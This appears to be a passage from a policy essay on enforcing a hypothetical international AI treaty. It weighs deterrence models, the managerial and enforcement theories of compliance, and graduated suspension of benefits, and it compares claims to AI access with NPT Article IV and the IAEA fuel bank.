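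A state that won such an advantage would also escape the penalty, because it would no longer need the treaty's chips or models and could perhaps take them. Patell and Guest make a similar point about reputation. States normally have a reason to keep their word because they expect to deal with each other again, but a dominant state might not care how the others treated it. The threat of suspension therefore matters only if the project fails, and a government that starts one presumably hopes it will succeed.

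Aarne and Petrie offer a model that is better suited to stakes of this size, because it compares outcomes with one another instead of pricing them in dollars. Two powers have an agreement, and each values keeping it at 1. If one cheats, the agreement collapses and both race. Cheating does not pay as long as

V × (1 − d) × w < 1

where V is the value of winning the race, d is the chance that the race ends in a catastrophe for both sides, and w is the chance that the first to cheat wins if there is no catastrophe. Losing the race counts as zero, as does a catastrophe. With V at 1.5 and d at 0.1, a state should keep the agreement unless it has at least a 74 percent chance of winning. Aarne and Petrie think that fast detection would make such good odds very unlikely.

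If membership benefits add b to the value of keeping the agreement, the right-hand side becomes 1 + b. Suppose winning is worth twice as much as the agreement, the risk of catastrophe is still 10 percent, and the first state to cheat has a 70 percent chance of winning. The left-hand side is then 1.26, so the benefits would have to add 26 percent to the value of everything the state has under the agreement, including its security and its whole economy. Subsidised models and a seat on a council would add far less than that. If the risk of catastrophe were one third, the left-hand side would be 0.93, and the state would comply without any benefits.

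In a contest this large, fear of the race and quick detection provide most of the deterrence. The model probably makes agreements look somewhat too stable, because it treats defeat by a rival as no better than a catastrophe. A government that prefers defeat to catastrophe has less to fear from racing.

It is also uncertain whether AI can deliver a decisive advantage. Patell and Guest regard the idea as speculative, partly because the winner would have to be almost safe from nuclear retaliation. Governments that share these doubts will see less to gain from cheating. But the historical record of leading states is discouraging. In *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024) found no clear example of major powers restricting the development of a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute.

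Withholding compute is more useful for stopping such a project than for punishing it. If a training run needs six months on pooled machines and inspectors discover it after two, the operator can end it that day. The state never gets the result, however highly it valued it. This works on a lagging state that depends on the members' chips, but a leading state can continue the run in its own data centres.

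## Punish or help: two theories of why states comply

The deterrence condition assumes that a government cheats because it expects to gain. Many violations happen for more ordinary reasons. A ministry misses a deadline because nobody there knows how to collect the data, or two governments read the same clause differently. Suspending such a state's benefits may achieve nothing or make the problem worse.

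Scholars have argued since the 1990s about which kind of violation is typical. Supporters of the managerial theory see most violations as problems to solve through reporting, help and persuasion. Supporters of the enforcement theory think states honor demanding commitments only if they would lose more than they gained by breaking them. The dispute matters for benefit suspension because supporters of the enforcement theory would withdraw technical help from a violator, while supporters of the managerial theory would probably send more.

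### The managerial theory

Abram Chayes, a former legal adviser to the US State Department, and Antonia Handler Chayes, a former under secretary of the US Air Force, developed the managerial theory. In *On Compliance* (1993), they assume that states generally tend to keep their treaties. They concede that nobody can prove this with statistics, since it is not obvious how to score cases such as Iraq, which invaded Iran and Kuwait but not Turkey or Jordan. They make the assumption for three practical reasons. Officials have too little time to reconsider every treaty, so following the rules becomes routine. Governments spend years negotiating treaties and can refuse terms that do not suit them. Most officials also feel some duty to obey the law.

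Those who favor help over punishment blame most apparent violations on unclear wording, lack of capacity and the time that large changes take. World trade rules banned import quotas, for instance, so the Nixon administration's lawyers arranged for Japanese steelmakers to limit their own sales "voluntarily". Lawyers could argue either way about whether this broke the rules. An AI treaty would have similar gaps. If a developer trains a model in five stages, each below the treaty's limit, governments could disagree in good faith about whether that is one training run or five.

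Capacity matters most where a treaty requires governments to control private companies. Any state can refrain from testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, but to cut air pollution it has to pass laws, hire inspectors and check power stations. Even rich states can fail at this. Inspectors found that Iraq's nuclear weapons programme had drawn on suppliers in the United States and West Germany, both of which had export controls.

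The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which limits chemicals that damage the ozone layer, had this problem from the start. Four years after governments signed it, only about half of its members had fully reported their use of the main chemicals, known as CFCs. Most of the others were developing countries. A group of experts concluded that these countries lacked the knowledge to collect the data, and a penalty would not have given them that knowledge.

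Chayes and Chayes also think a treaty can survive a good deal of non-compliance, much as motorways work although many drivers exceed the speed limit. Their hardest case is a radar that the Soviet Union built near Krasnoyarsk. A 1972 treaty with the United States allowed early-warning radars only along the edge of each country's territory, facing outward. This one stood about 700 kilometres from the nearest border and faced across Siberia. The two governments argued about it for years, but the United States never seriously considered leaving the treaty. Eventually the Soviet government admitted the breach and agreed to remove the radar.

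However, the United States combined persuasion with pressure by making progress on future arms agreements depend on resolving the dispute, so the Soviet Union stood to lose something it wanted. Patience may have saved the treaty, but some observers thought that American silence about earlier radars in doubtful positions had encouraged the Soviet Union to build at Krasnoyarsk.

### Membership penalties in the managerial theory

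In their 1995 book *The New Sovereignty*, the two lawyers rejected the loss of membership rights, along with economic and military sanctions, as a general way of securing compliance. Treaties rarely grant the power to punish, members rarely use it, and punishment seldom works. A great power usually has to lead the effort, so penalties fall unevenly and seem illegitimate to many states. Perez (1996), in *Who Killed Sovereignty*, quotes their judgment that coercion is "as misguided as it is costly".

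The nuclear agency's record fits this description quite well, since American pressure protected Israel's membership rights. But the book also argues that a state's sovereignty now consists largely of "membership in reasonably good standing" in international regimes, which implies that losing that standing ought to hurt.

Hathaway and Shapiro take roughly this view in *Outcasting*. They use the term to mean denying a rule-breaker the benefits of cooperation and membership without using force. They regard outcasting as a way of enforcing law in its own right, and find it in bodies as different as the WTO and the Universal Postal Union.

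A managerial theorist could answer that excluding a state ends the discussions that might have changed its mind. This is a good argument against expulsion but a weaker one against a suspension like Syria's, under which the government could still attend meetings and was still bound by its duties.

### Depth of cooperation

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, accept that compliance is generally high and penalties are rare, but deny that this makes penalties unnecessary.

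They imagine a school board member who wants to cut music budgets. She attends fifteen concerts in her own district, where orchestras have lost three quarters of their rehearsals, and fifteen in a district that has kept them. Players in both districts make equally few mistakes, so she decides rehearsals are useless. But orchestras that rehearse less may choose easier music. Governments likewise avoid negotiating treaties they expect members to keep breaking, so high compliance may only mean that the treaties require little.

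Downs and colleagues use the term "depth of cooperation" for how far a treaty moves states from what they would have done without it. Suppose two states would each carry out ten very large training runs a year without a treaty. A treaty would be shallow if each state gave up one run and deep if each gave up eight. The values below are invented.

| | Shallow treaty | Deep treaty |
| --- | --- | --- |
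| Runs each state gives up | 1 | 8 |
| Yearly value to each state of the other's restraint | $3 billion | $30 billion |
| Yearly cost of its own restraint | $1 billion | $25 billion |
| Yearly net benefit of the treaty | $2 billion | $5 billion |
| Gain from cheating for one year | $1 billion | $25 billion |
| Suspension needed to deter cheating | 1 year | 8 years |

The deep treaty is better for both states but much more tempting to break. A state that cheats for a year avoids the cost of its own restraint while still benefiting from the other's. If the other state then suspends the treaty, the cheater loses the treaty's net benefit for as long as the suspension lasts. The last row assumes that the other state always detects the cheating after a year, and again uses a discount factor of 0.9. Even a permanent suspension of the deep treaty would cost the cheater only $45 billion, so it could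 not deter a violation that gained $50 billion.

If neither state was willing to suspend the treaty for eight years, they would probably sign the shallow one. An observer would then see excellent compliance and no penalties, and might conclude that penalties do not matter.

Downs and colleagues get a similar result with tariffs. In their model, two countries start with tariffs of 100 percent and agree to reduce them. A threat of two periods of punishment can sustain a cut of 5 percent, but even a threat of endless punishment cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37 percent.

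They add that a violator must lose at least as much from the penalty as it could gain from the violation, but the penalty does not have to match the offence. This creates a legal difficulty because countermeasures must be proportionate to the injury, which may be much smaller than the violator's gain. Members that want a stronger penalty would have to write it into their treaty.

### What the evidence can settle

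The two camps disagree less than it may seem, and mainly about demanding treaties. Downs writes in *Enforcement and the Evolution of Cooperation* that managerial scholars treat formal enforcement provisions as almost irrelevant. But the managerial scholars Chayes and Chayes accepted in 1993 that some states cheat deliberately, and Downs and colleagues accept that formal sanctions are hard to organise.

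There are few deep agreements to study. Downs and colleagues point out that SALT II, a 1979 arms agreement, restricted missile launchers but allowed the number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50 to 70 percent. They also argue that the Montreal Protocol was shallower than it looked, since most of the early cuts in CFCs came before ratification. World trade rules did become deeper in the 1990s, and their penalties became stronger at the same time.

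The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 is hard for the enforcement theory to explain. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy a whole class of missiles, and the treaty had inspections but no set penalties. Downs and colleagues suspect that such agreements only seem to require deep cooperation, because Soviet politics was changing anyway. They may be right, but similar arguments could explain away almost any counterexample. The treaty lasted until 2019, when the United States left after accusing Russia of deploying a banned missile.

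Oil tankers are a better test because governments changed the rules partway through. From 1954 a treaty limited how much oil ships could discharge at sea, but they discharged at least three times the legal amount. In 1978 governments agreed to require separate ballast tanks, which made most of the discharges unnecessary. The tanks were expensive and took up cargo space, yet compliance was almost perfect.

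A managerial theorist would say that the new rule made violations visible, since an inspector in port can see a missing tank but not a discharge in mid-ocean. Downs and colleagues emphasise that ports could also detain or turn away a ship without the right certificate, and that a day's detention cost the operator about $20,000. The two changes came together, so the case cannot show which mattered more. It does suggest that an AI treaty should regulate equipment that inspectors can count, such as chips, and let whoever controls access refuse it without a vote of all the members.

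Fisheries fit the managerial theory less well. Rich countries were often the main violators of catch limits, although they could have afforded to monitor their boats. They saw little reason to restrain their fishermen when other countries' fishermen would ignore the limits.

Later researchers tested the orchestra argument on monetary rules. Members of the International Monetary Fund can accept a duty not to restrict payments for ordinary foreign trade. Beth Simmons found in 2000 that states that had accepted this duty imposed fewer restrictions. In 2005 Jana von Stein argued that this was mostly because the states that accepted it were already likely to comply. Simmons and Daniel Hopkins replied the same year. They compared similar states and still found that accepting the duty had an effect. So easy promises probably explain some but not all of the high compliance, at least with monetary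 rules.

The managerial side also argues that a state likely to be found out expects to gain less from cheating, even if nobody punishes it. Downs and colleagues answer that being found out matters only because of how others react. In AI, that reaction need not be an official penalty, since the fear of starting a race might be enough to deter cheating.

Perez concludes from North Korea's nuclear programme that governments need to be able both to declare a breach and to manage non-compliance. That seems right for AI too, though governments would still have difficulty telling which kind of violator they are dealing with.

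### A state with no inspectors

Imagine a small state that joins an AI treaty and must report every data centre above a certain size each year. Its digital ministry has three officials, none of whom has ever inspected a data centre. Private companies own the buildings, and one foreign owner refuses to say what is inside. The state misses the reporting deadline.

If the treaty body responded by cutting technical help, the state would lose training that might enable it to produce next year's report. Taking away its vote would do less damage but would not help it learn to count its chips. The body would do better to send inspectors for a few weeks and ask chip makers for their sales records. The other members need the information quickly in any case, because somebody else could easily hide a data centre in a country that cannot count its own.

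A government might claim incapacity as an excuse, and other members can test the claim fairly easily by offering inspectors. A ministry that really lacks staff has good reason to accept. If it refuses, the others should become more suspicious, though some governments would refuse for fear of spying. If the ministry accepts help for three years and still files nothing, it probably knows how to report but treats reporting as a low priority. A small penalty, such as a pause in new subsidies, might then get a minister's attention.

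### A state that hides a training run

Suppose a state buys chips through several front companies, installs them in a building registered as a weather-forecasting centre, and starts a training run far above the treaty's limit. Its engineers learned their trade on the treaty's own courses, so the state does not lack the capacity to comply. A government that thought the run was legal would have had little reason to disguise it.

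Continuing to help this state could support the violation. Its engineers could use what they learn on the next course in the secret project, and free computing time for its universities would leave more of its own chips for that project. The members should cut off both, along with new chip licences. They should keep helping it guard the model against theft, because they would suffer too if criminals stole it.

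The treaty body would first need to find out who did the hiding. If a company deceived its own government, that government is much like the small state with no inspectors, and the members should help it take control of the site while suppliers cut off the company. A government that was deceived should be willing to let inspectors in at once.

The members still need to persuade a guilty government to stop the run, open the site and account for every copy of the model. It is unlikely to do so if it expects the same treatment whether or not it cooperates.

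### A ladder of responses

Members could combine the two theories by starting with help and adding penalties if help fails. The times below are illustrative.

| Step | What the treaty body does | Time allowed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Consultation | Asks the state in private what went wrong | 30 days |
| Assistance | Sends experts and inspectors to help correct it | 90 days |
| Warning | Publishes its findings and names the benefits at risk | 30 days |
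| Partial suspension | Withdraws benefits connected with the violation, such as pooled compute | 90 days |
| Full suspension | Withdraws the vote and other benefits, except safety warnings, repairs and essential services | Until the state complies |
| Restoration | Returns benefits in stages as inspectors confirm each correction | Depends on the violation |

The early steps are useful even against a state that cheats deliberately. A state that has refused inspectors and ignored a public warning can hardly claim that it misunderstood the rules, so its allies will find it harder to vote against a suspension.

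In 1992, the Montreal Protocol's members adopted a short list of possible responses to non-compliance. It begins with assistance, including help with collecting data, then moves to cautions, and ends with the suspension of particular rights, such as those concerning trade and funding. Members can use more than one response at a time. In 1995, after Russia said that it could not stop making CFCs on schedule, they recommended financial help but also restricted its exports of the chemicals. Russia ended production in 2000, and donors paid much of the cost of closing the factories.

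### When a violation is faster than the ladder

The main weakness of a ladder is that it takes time. On the schedule in the table, 150 days pass before the state loses anything. A 100-day training run would finish seven weeks before the first penalty. A dishonest government could also use the assistance stage to delay, by welcoming experts and showing them the wrong buildings. In 1994, North Korea destroyed the evidence in its reactor fuel within weeks.

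*Cooperation Deterrence and the Ecology of Regulatory Enforcement*, a study of how regulators deal with companies, finds that lenient enforcement works only if companies care enough about their future dealings with the regulator to give up quick gains from evasion. Under an AI treaty, that condition easily holds when a state is tempted to file a data-centre report late, but not when it is tempted to run a secret project that might make the treaty irrelevant.

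Members could partly deal with this by letting the treaty body skip steps. Deliberate concealment or a refusal to admit inspectors would justify starting at partial suspension, and the draft clause discussed earlier would allow an immediate cut-off for the suspected laboratory. But whoever makes that decision may hesitate or come under pressure from the violator's allies.

A treaty could make suspension automatic by naming certain events and requiring suppliers to stop specified benefits as soon as one occurred. Members would vote only on whether to restore the benefits. World trade rules moved in this direction in the 1990s, when the WTO made rulings almost automatic. Before that, countries had approved retaliation under the trade rules only once.

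The danger of automatic suspension is false alarms. Suppose a treaty has 60 members, and its monitoring system wrongly reports a hidden training run in 2 percent of them each year, or 1.2 false alarms a year. If a real hidden run happens once every five years and the system catches 70 percent of them, it will produce 0.14 true alarms a year. Nearly nine in ten automatic suspensions would then penalize states that had done nothing wrong.

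Members could require more evidence before suspension begins, but that would bring back some of the delay. A better option is to keep the automatic part small. A suspicious signal could cut off new computing time for one data centre for ten days while inspectors visit. A broader suspension could follow automatically if the government refused to let them in, since a refusal is much easier to establish than the purpose of a training run. The treaty would have to define refusal carefully to exclude problems such as a closed airport or a delayed visa. Even then, a leading state could continue the run in its own data centres.

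## Do states have a right to the technology that others could withhold?

Every penalty discussed so far depends on members being free to withhold the treaty's benefits. Many governments deny that states have this freedom with nuclear technology, and some now make similar claims about AI.

If access to chips is a privilege that states earn by following the rules, withdrawing it is part of the bargain they accepted on joining. If access is a right, the members who withdraw it have to show that the treaty lets them limit it and that the limit goes no further than the violation justifies. They should also expect more resistance, because every other state with the same right has reason to fear the precedent. Developing countries feared this when the IAEA cut Iran's assistance in 2007, although the agency stopped only ten projects.

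### The text of Article IV

The fullest dispute over such a right is about Article IV of the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT). Under paragraph 1, nothing in the treaty affects its members' "inalienable right" to research, produce and use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes "without discrimination and in conformity with Articles I and ..." (UN Office for Disarmament Affairs, *Text of the Treaty*). Article I forbids the nuclear-armed members to hand over nuclear weapons or help others make them, and Article II forbids the other members to make or acquire them.

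In paragraph 2, all members separately undertake to facilitate "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information for peaceful uses, and all have a right to take part in it. Members able to do so should also help others develop nuclear energy, with due regard for poorer regions. The Arms Control Association's *The Right to Peaceful Use of Nuclear Energy* stresses that these are obligations and go beyond recognising a right.

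The article does not name a technology, a quantity, a price or a supplier, which has left governments and lawyers plenty to argue about.

### Does the right cover enrichment?

The treaty mentions neither enrichment nor reprocessing (extracting plutonium from used fuel). Those who think the right covers both rely on the word "production" and the lack of any exception. They can also point out that Japan, Germany, the Netherlands and Brazil enrich uranium but have no nuclear weapons.

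Their opponents argue from the treaty's purpose. The machines that make reactor fuel can also make the core of a bomb, so a right to enrich would let a state get within weeks of a weapon without breaking a rule. Arms Control Wonk's *What Does Article IV Mean?* (2008) already described the article's meaning as a perennial debate among the blog's readers.

The right depends heavily on the phrase "peaceful purposes". *What's Intent Got to Do With It?*, a law journal article about the phrase, describes the paragraph containing it as perhaps the most controversial in the treaty. Inspectors can count centrifuges, but they cannot see what purpose a government plans to use them for in ten years. They would have the same trouble with a data centre, so a right to "peaceful AI" would settle very little.

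### Is anyone obliged to supply it?

A right can be a freedom from interference or a claim that somebody else must satisfy. A supplier that stops deliveries has not infringed Article IV if the article protects only a state's freedom to build its own reactors, but it needs a legal excuse if the article gives states a claim to be supplied.

Paragraph 1 seems to protect a freedom. It leaves an existing right alone, and a right that predates the treaty can hardly have included a claim on other countries' factories. Paragraph 2 does create duties, but the words "facilitate" and "possible" give each supplier wide discretion. Suppliers used it in 2011, when the Nuclear Suppliers Group, an informal club of exporters, agreed not to sell enrichment or reprocessing technology to states that don't meet certain conditions, such as accepting full inspections.

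Some countries that wanted this technology call the restrictions a breach of the bargain. New Paradigms Forum's *NPT Article IV*, a speech to a conference of the treaty's members, calls the complaint that other states are wrongfully blocking access "spurious."

Paragraph 2 is probably best read as requiring members to give each other some real cooperation, but not any particular item. A supplier would break it by refusing all nuclear trade with a compliant state for no reason, but probably not by selling that state a reactor and its fuel while withholding an enrichment plant.

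### Does a violator lose the right?

The Heritage Foundation's *Assessing "Rights" Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty* argues that states may exercise the right only in conformity with Articles I and II. On this view, a state that is building a bomb cannot appeal to Article IV, and few lawyers would disagree in so clear a case.

It is harder to say whether a state loses the right by hiding an enrichment plant. The condition in Article IV does not mention Article III, which requires states without nuclear weapons to accept inspection. A state that hides a plant has broken Article III, but it may not yet have broken Article II. In 1995 the members agreed in a conference decision to describe the right as subject to Article III as well, but they did not amend the treaty.

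Daniel Joyner, a law professor, argued in a 2011 book that governments with nuclear weapons, especially the United States, had put too much weight on preventing proliferation and too little on peaceful use and disarmament. A former official who ran US policy on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty from 1998 to 2002 criticized the book in a review published by the Arms Control Association. The reviewer had also disliked much of the Bush administration's approach, but saw this as a disagreement about policy, not about what the treaty means.

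Article IV makes most sense if a violation suspends the right without ending it. The right would not be "inalienable" if one violation could end it permanently, and the conformity requirement would be meaningless if violations had no effect. A state that corrects its violation should therefore regain access, as a well-designed suspension clause would also provide.

### Iran's entitlement argument

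Iran argues that it joined the treaty as a state without nuclear weapons, that the treaty gives such states a right to enrich uranium for peaceful purposes, and that denying this right to Iran alone is discrimination. Pandey (2026), writing for an Indian defence institute, has some sympathy with this argument. In Pandey's account, Iran challenged a norm of denying states enrichment and reprocessing, and the 2015 nuclear deal then made Iran's enrichment normal, subject to inspection.

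One reply is that the Iran nuclear deal set no precedent. The UN Security Council said so when it endorsed the deal in Resolution 2231, so other states cannot cite Iran's centrifuges as proof that they too have a right to enrich uranium.

Another reply relies on the condition in Article IV. Iran concealed nuclear work for years, and the IAEA's Board found it in breach of its safeguards agreement in 2005 and again in 2025. Whether this conduct suspends the right depends on whether the condition includes compliance with Article III. At a conference in May 2026, the American delegate added that Iran had enriched uranium to levels with "no civilian purpose". If so, the right would not cover that material.

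The strongest legal reply rests on the Security Council's authority, which applies even if Iran is right about Article IV. UN members must carry out the council's binding decisions, and under the UN Charter those duties prevail over other treaties. When the council ordered Iran to stop enriching in 2006, Iran had to comply even if the NPT would otherwise have allowed it to enrich. The weak point is that Iran, China and Russia deny that the old resolutions came back into force in September 2025.

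Whatever its legal merits, the argument that enrichment is an inalienable right has been politically useful to Iran. It made every concession on enrichment harder to defend at home, because a government that gives up a right, and not just a privilege, looks as if it has surrendered.

### The 2026 Review Conference

The treaty's 191 members meet about every five years to review it, and could in principle agree on what Article IV means. They did not do so in May 2026, when the review conference became the third in a row to end without consensus. The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) reports that the conference president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, went through four versions of a final document and then decided not to put the last one forward for adoption.

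Early drafts contained long passages on Iran's breaches and the attacks on its nuclear sites. By the fourth draft, only one paragraph remained, in brackets to mark disagreement, including a line that Iran "can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Conference at UN to review nuclear nonproliferation treaty fails to reach agreement* (2026) reports that Viet called this provision "a very important reason" for the failure, though he said nobody had blocked consensus. The American delegate said Iran had held the other members hostage. Iran's delegate accused the United States and Israel of misusing the conference after attacking his country.

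The line in brackets was about weapons, which Article II already forbids Iran to acquire, so the failure is almost no evidence of whether Iran may enrich uranium. It does show how hard it is to clarify a vague right later, since a conference that works by consensus needs the agreement of the state under discussion. Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* notes that members still expressed general support for peaceful nuclear technology under safeguards. They will not hold another review until 2031.

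### Conditions the IAEA may not impose

The IAEA's statute handles the problem differently, by banning political and other conditions that are incompatible with it (Article III.C). The agency can insist on inspections, because the statute provides for them, but it could not insist that a member change its vote at the United Nations or buy its reactors from a particular country.

The IAEA statute does not entitle any state to be supplied with nuclear material. Under Article IX, members may offer the IAEA whatever quantities "they deem advisable". Article IV.C links the "rights and benefits" of membership to members carrying out their duties in good faith.

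An AI treaty could usefully copy Article III.C. The clause would let members withhold chips from a state that hid a training run, but not over a trade dispute. It would also stop suppliers from making access depend on loyalty to one bloc, which became an issue in 2026.

### What governments have claimed about AI

On 1 July 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted without a vote a resolution drafted by China, *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence*. It calls for a "fair, open, inclusive and non-discriminatory business environment", according to ABC News' *UN adopts Chinese resolution with US support on closing the gap*. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, used the occasion to attack planned American limits on investment in Chinese AI. But the text in Digital Watch's *UNGA Resolution on enhancing international cooperation on AI* refers to transferring technology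 "on mutually agreed terms", so the resolution does not oblige a supplier that rejects the terms to transfer anything.

In September 2024 governments adopted the Global Digital Compact, a UN agreement on digital policy. They asked for voluntary ways to finance AI capacity in poorer countries. They also set up a regular Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which Dennis and colleagues thought might host talks on sharing AI's benefits.

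The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, with delegations from 163 countries. The South Centre, an organisation of developing countries, warned there that most developing countries risk "entrenching dependence on external AI solutions", including systems trained on their own national data, and called for rules that make benefit sharing easier (South Centre's *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026)). According to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*, the co-chairs' summary describes access to AI as only a start, because countries also need the capacity to develop and govern it. CADE also describes a civil-society statement that goes further, proposing a global public computing facility open to researchers from developing countries and recognition of "development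 sovereignty" as a core principle.

China presents itself as the defender of these demands. A foreign ministry spokesperson, Mao Ning, said in June that its initiatives aim at an "open, equal-footed, just, and non-discriminatory environment" for AI development (Xinhua's *AI not owned by major countries* (2026)). China has since set up a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which it says will make AI technology and services more accessible. In September it brought representatives of 37 countries to Beijing for training, and an assistant foreign minister warned them against letting "individual countries and a handful of enterprises" monopolise AI resources (Global Times' *China to work with all parties to ensure AI delivers sustainable value* (2026)).

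Two disputes with Washington followed. In August, the United States reportedly planned to tell the countries in its AI Opportunity Partnership that they could not also belong to "duplicative initiatives". The ministry answered that all countries "have the right to choose their cooperation partners" (Xinhua's *China opposes camp-based confrontation on AI* (2026)). In November, the United States, India and eight other countries signed a declaration on securing AI supply chains, part of a grouping called Pax Silica (Deccan Chronicle's *India, US, Eight Other Nations Sign Declaration To Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026)). When a reporter asked about it, Mao Ning called AI "a shared asset of humanity" and said there should be "no drawing lines along ideological differences or forming exclusive groupings" (Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning’s Regular Press Conference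 on November 16, 2026*).

### Political statements and legal rights

These statements do not give any state a legal right to advanced AI. The General Assembly can only make recommendations on a matter like this, the Global Digital Compact is not a treaty, and statements made at a press conference are not binding. Resolutions can help show that a customary rule exists, but only if states also behave as though they were bound by it. The United States, for one, does not, since it controls chip exports.

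The claims also differ in what they would require. If every government accepted a right to choose one's partners, the United States could no longer punish a country for joining a Chinese organisation, but no company would have to sell anyone chips. The phrase "shared asset" sounds more like a claim to be supplied, but the ministry has not said who would have to supply what to whom.

The word "non-discriminatory" could complicate benefit suspension, because a suspended state would certainly call its treatment discrimination. The natural reply is that a penalty is not discriminatory if it is for conduct named in the treaty and would apply to any member that did the same. Excluding every company from one country, regardless of conduct, is much harder to defend on that basis. Drafters who use the word should specify which of these measures it prohibits.

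Political claims still affect whether states will sign a treaty. Diplomats who have spent years calling AI a shared asset will find it awkward to sign one that treats access as a favour.

### Dependence and the reason to comply

Critics of conditional access say that it preserves the inequality it claims to reduce. Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025), in *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, argue that sharing under a supplier's control may "mirror dependency", since the supplier decides what to give and can stop giving it. They are doubtful because of earlier schemes. In global health, for example, developing countries have supplied genetic material for research but usually failed to get the resulting products, such as those for pandemics. As the United States and China compete for influence, other countries also have to choose between two suppliers with their own agendas. Chatham House's *Can the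 UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) describes the same choice, between closed American systems and open-weight Chinese models.

The threat of suspension adds to the risk of coercion described earlier. A dependent state may also never build its own industry, because the subsidised foreign model is always better and cheaper.

The obvious objection to unconditional access is that a state could cheat and still keep its chips and models, so it would have no reason to comply. The states that follow the rules would bear the burden. Members would also be supplying computing power to a government they know is misusing it, and a treaty on a dangerous technology is unlikely to last long under those conditions.

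These positions are closer than they look. Wiaterek also co-wrote *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2025), which defines benefit sharing as fair access "under conditions of safety" and makes the non-proliferation of dangerous capabilities one of its three pillars. The dispute is therefore mainly about who writes the conditions and who can cut off the supply, rather than whether to attach conditions at all. Wiaterek and Snoeij want developing countries to find their own bargaining power, and suggest that India could use the size of its market to get better terms. India's signature on the Pax Silica declaration suggests that it may prefer to bargain from inside an American grouping.

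### Ways to draft a right of access

An AI treaty could deny any right to benefits, make the right conditional, protect a small part of it absolutely, or promise supply from a common reserve. Drafters could combine the last three.

| Option | Strength of the penalty | Willingness to join |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No right | Easy to impose, but members rely less on the benefits | Suits leading states; puts off lagging ones |
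| Right conditional on verified compliance | Strong if inspectors can establish a violation | Attractive to lagging states that trust the inspectors |
| Guaranteed minimum that survives suspension | Weaker by the value of the minimum | Reassures lagging states; costs suppliers something |
| Supply through a multilateral reserve | Stronger, because compliant members can count on supply | Reassures lagging states; suppliers lose some control |

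If states had no right to the technology, suppliers could withhold it at any time without having to justify the decision. This would weaken the penalty, even though it looks like the toughest option, just as unreliable supply did in the worked example.

A conditional right would give compliant members a legal claim and take it away from violators. The clause might read:

> A member may claim the benefits in the annex for as long as inspectors can verify its compliance.

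The treaty's wording determines what happens when inspectors are unsure whether a member is complying. If access lasts only "as long as inspectors can verify" compliance, the member loses its claim, which is harsh on a state whose small ministry cannot count its own data centres. But a member that hides its violations well would keep its access under a clause that says "unless inspectors find a violation". One compromise would be to require verified compliance for access to large amounts of computing power, and proof of a violation before withdrawing anything else.

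Leading states may refuse any clause that turns access to their companies' technology from a benefit into a right. The Law of the Sea Convention of 1982 required firms that mined the deep seabed to make their technology available to an international mining enterprise on fair terms. The United States stayed out, partly for this reason, and so did several other industrial countries. In 1994 governments agreed to drop the requirement. Germany, Japan and the United Kingdom then joined, but the United States has not.

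A guaranteed minimum would be a level of service that no vote could remove. The draft suspension clause set out earlier contains a modest one, covering hospitals and emergency, water and power services. A broader version might promise every country a fixed amount of hosted access per person.

How much a guaranteed minimum weakens deterrence depends on its size. The invented lagging state gets $4 billion a year in benefits, and by cheating it would gain $3 billion but expects to lose $7.4 billion. A minimum worth $5 a year for each of 10 million people comes to $50 million a year, and would reduce the expected loss by less than $0.1 billion. The threat of suspension would stop working only if the minimum were worth about $2.4 billion a year. Members can also guarantee a model no better than the best open-weight one, which would barely weaken deterrence. A suspended state could get that model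 anyway, so the guarantee would mostly save it the trouble and expense of running it.

The minimum should consist of hosted services and not chips, since the members would otherwise be guaranteeing a violator the means to continue.

### A reserve like the IAEA's fuel bank

The IAEA owns a store of low-enriched uranium, the kind that power reactors use, at a metallurgical plant in eastern Kazakhstan. Its Board approved the store in December 2010, after donors had pledged about $150 million, including $50 million from a private American group, the Nuclear Threat Initiative. The first uranium arrived in October 2019. The store can hold up to 90 tonnes, roughly enough to fill the core of one large reactor.

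A state can buy fuel from the bank if its normal supply has failed and it cannot get fuel on the market or from another government. It must also have an agreement for full inspections in force, and the Board must not be considering any problem with its compliance. The state pays the market price. The Board set these conditions in advance so that a state in need would not have to win a political vote.

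Some developing countries suspected that the bank was a way to make them give up enrichment, so the Board stated that using it would not affect a state's right to produce its own fuel. This concession was sensible, but it limits what the bank can do, because a state that wants its own centrifuges can still build them and say it does not trust foreign suppliers.

For AI, the treaty body could create a reserve by owning data centres in several countries and holding licences to run good models on them. If a supplier cut off a compliant member for its own reasons, the member would move its essential work to the reserve. A member suspended for a violation would lose access to the reserve too, apart from any guaranteed minimum. In the invented example, the risk of arbitrary, permanent cut-offs reduced the expected loss from cheating from $7.4 billion to $4.1 billion. A reserve that fully replaced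 the lost supply would undo this reduction, so it would both protect compliant states and strengthen the penalty.

The reserve would be more expensive to run than the fuel bank, because uranium keeps for decades, while chips and models go out of date in a few years and the body would have to keep replacing them. A small reserve could also fail when members most needed it. If users all over the world lost access at once, as in June 2026, a reserve large enough for three countries would be little help to a hundred.

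Two rules in the IAEA's statute are worth copying for a shared reserve of AI chips. The agency must spread its stores so that no one country or region holds too much nuclear material, and a government that contributes material may not choose which project gets it. If the rule on contributors applied to AI, a donor's chips might serve a compliant country that the donor had just cut off. The reserve would exist to help countries in that position, so leading states would probably object to it.
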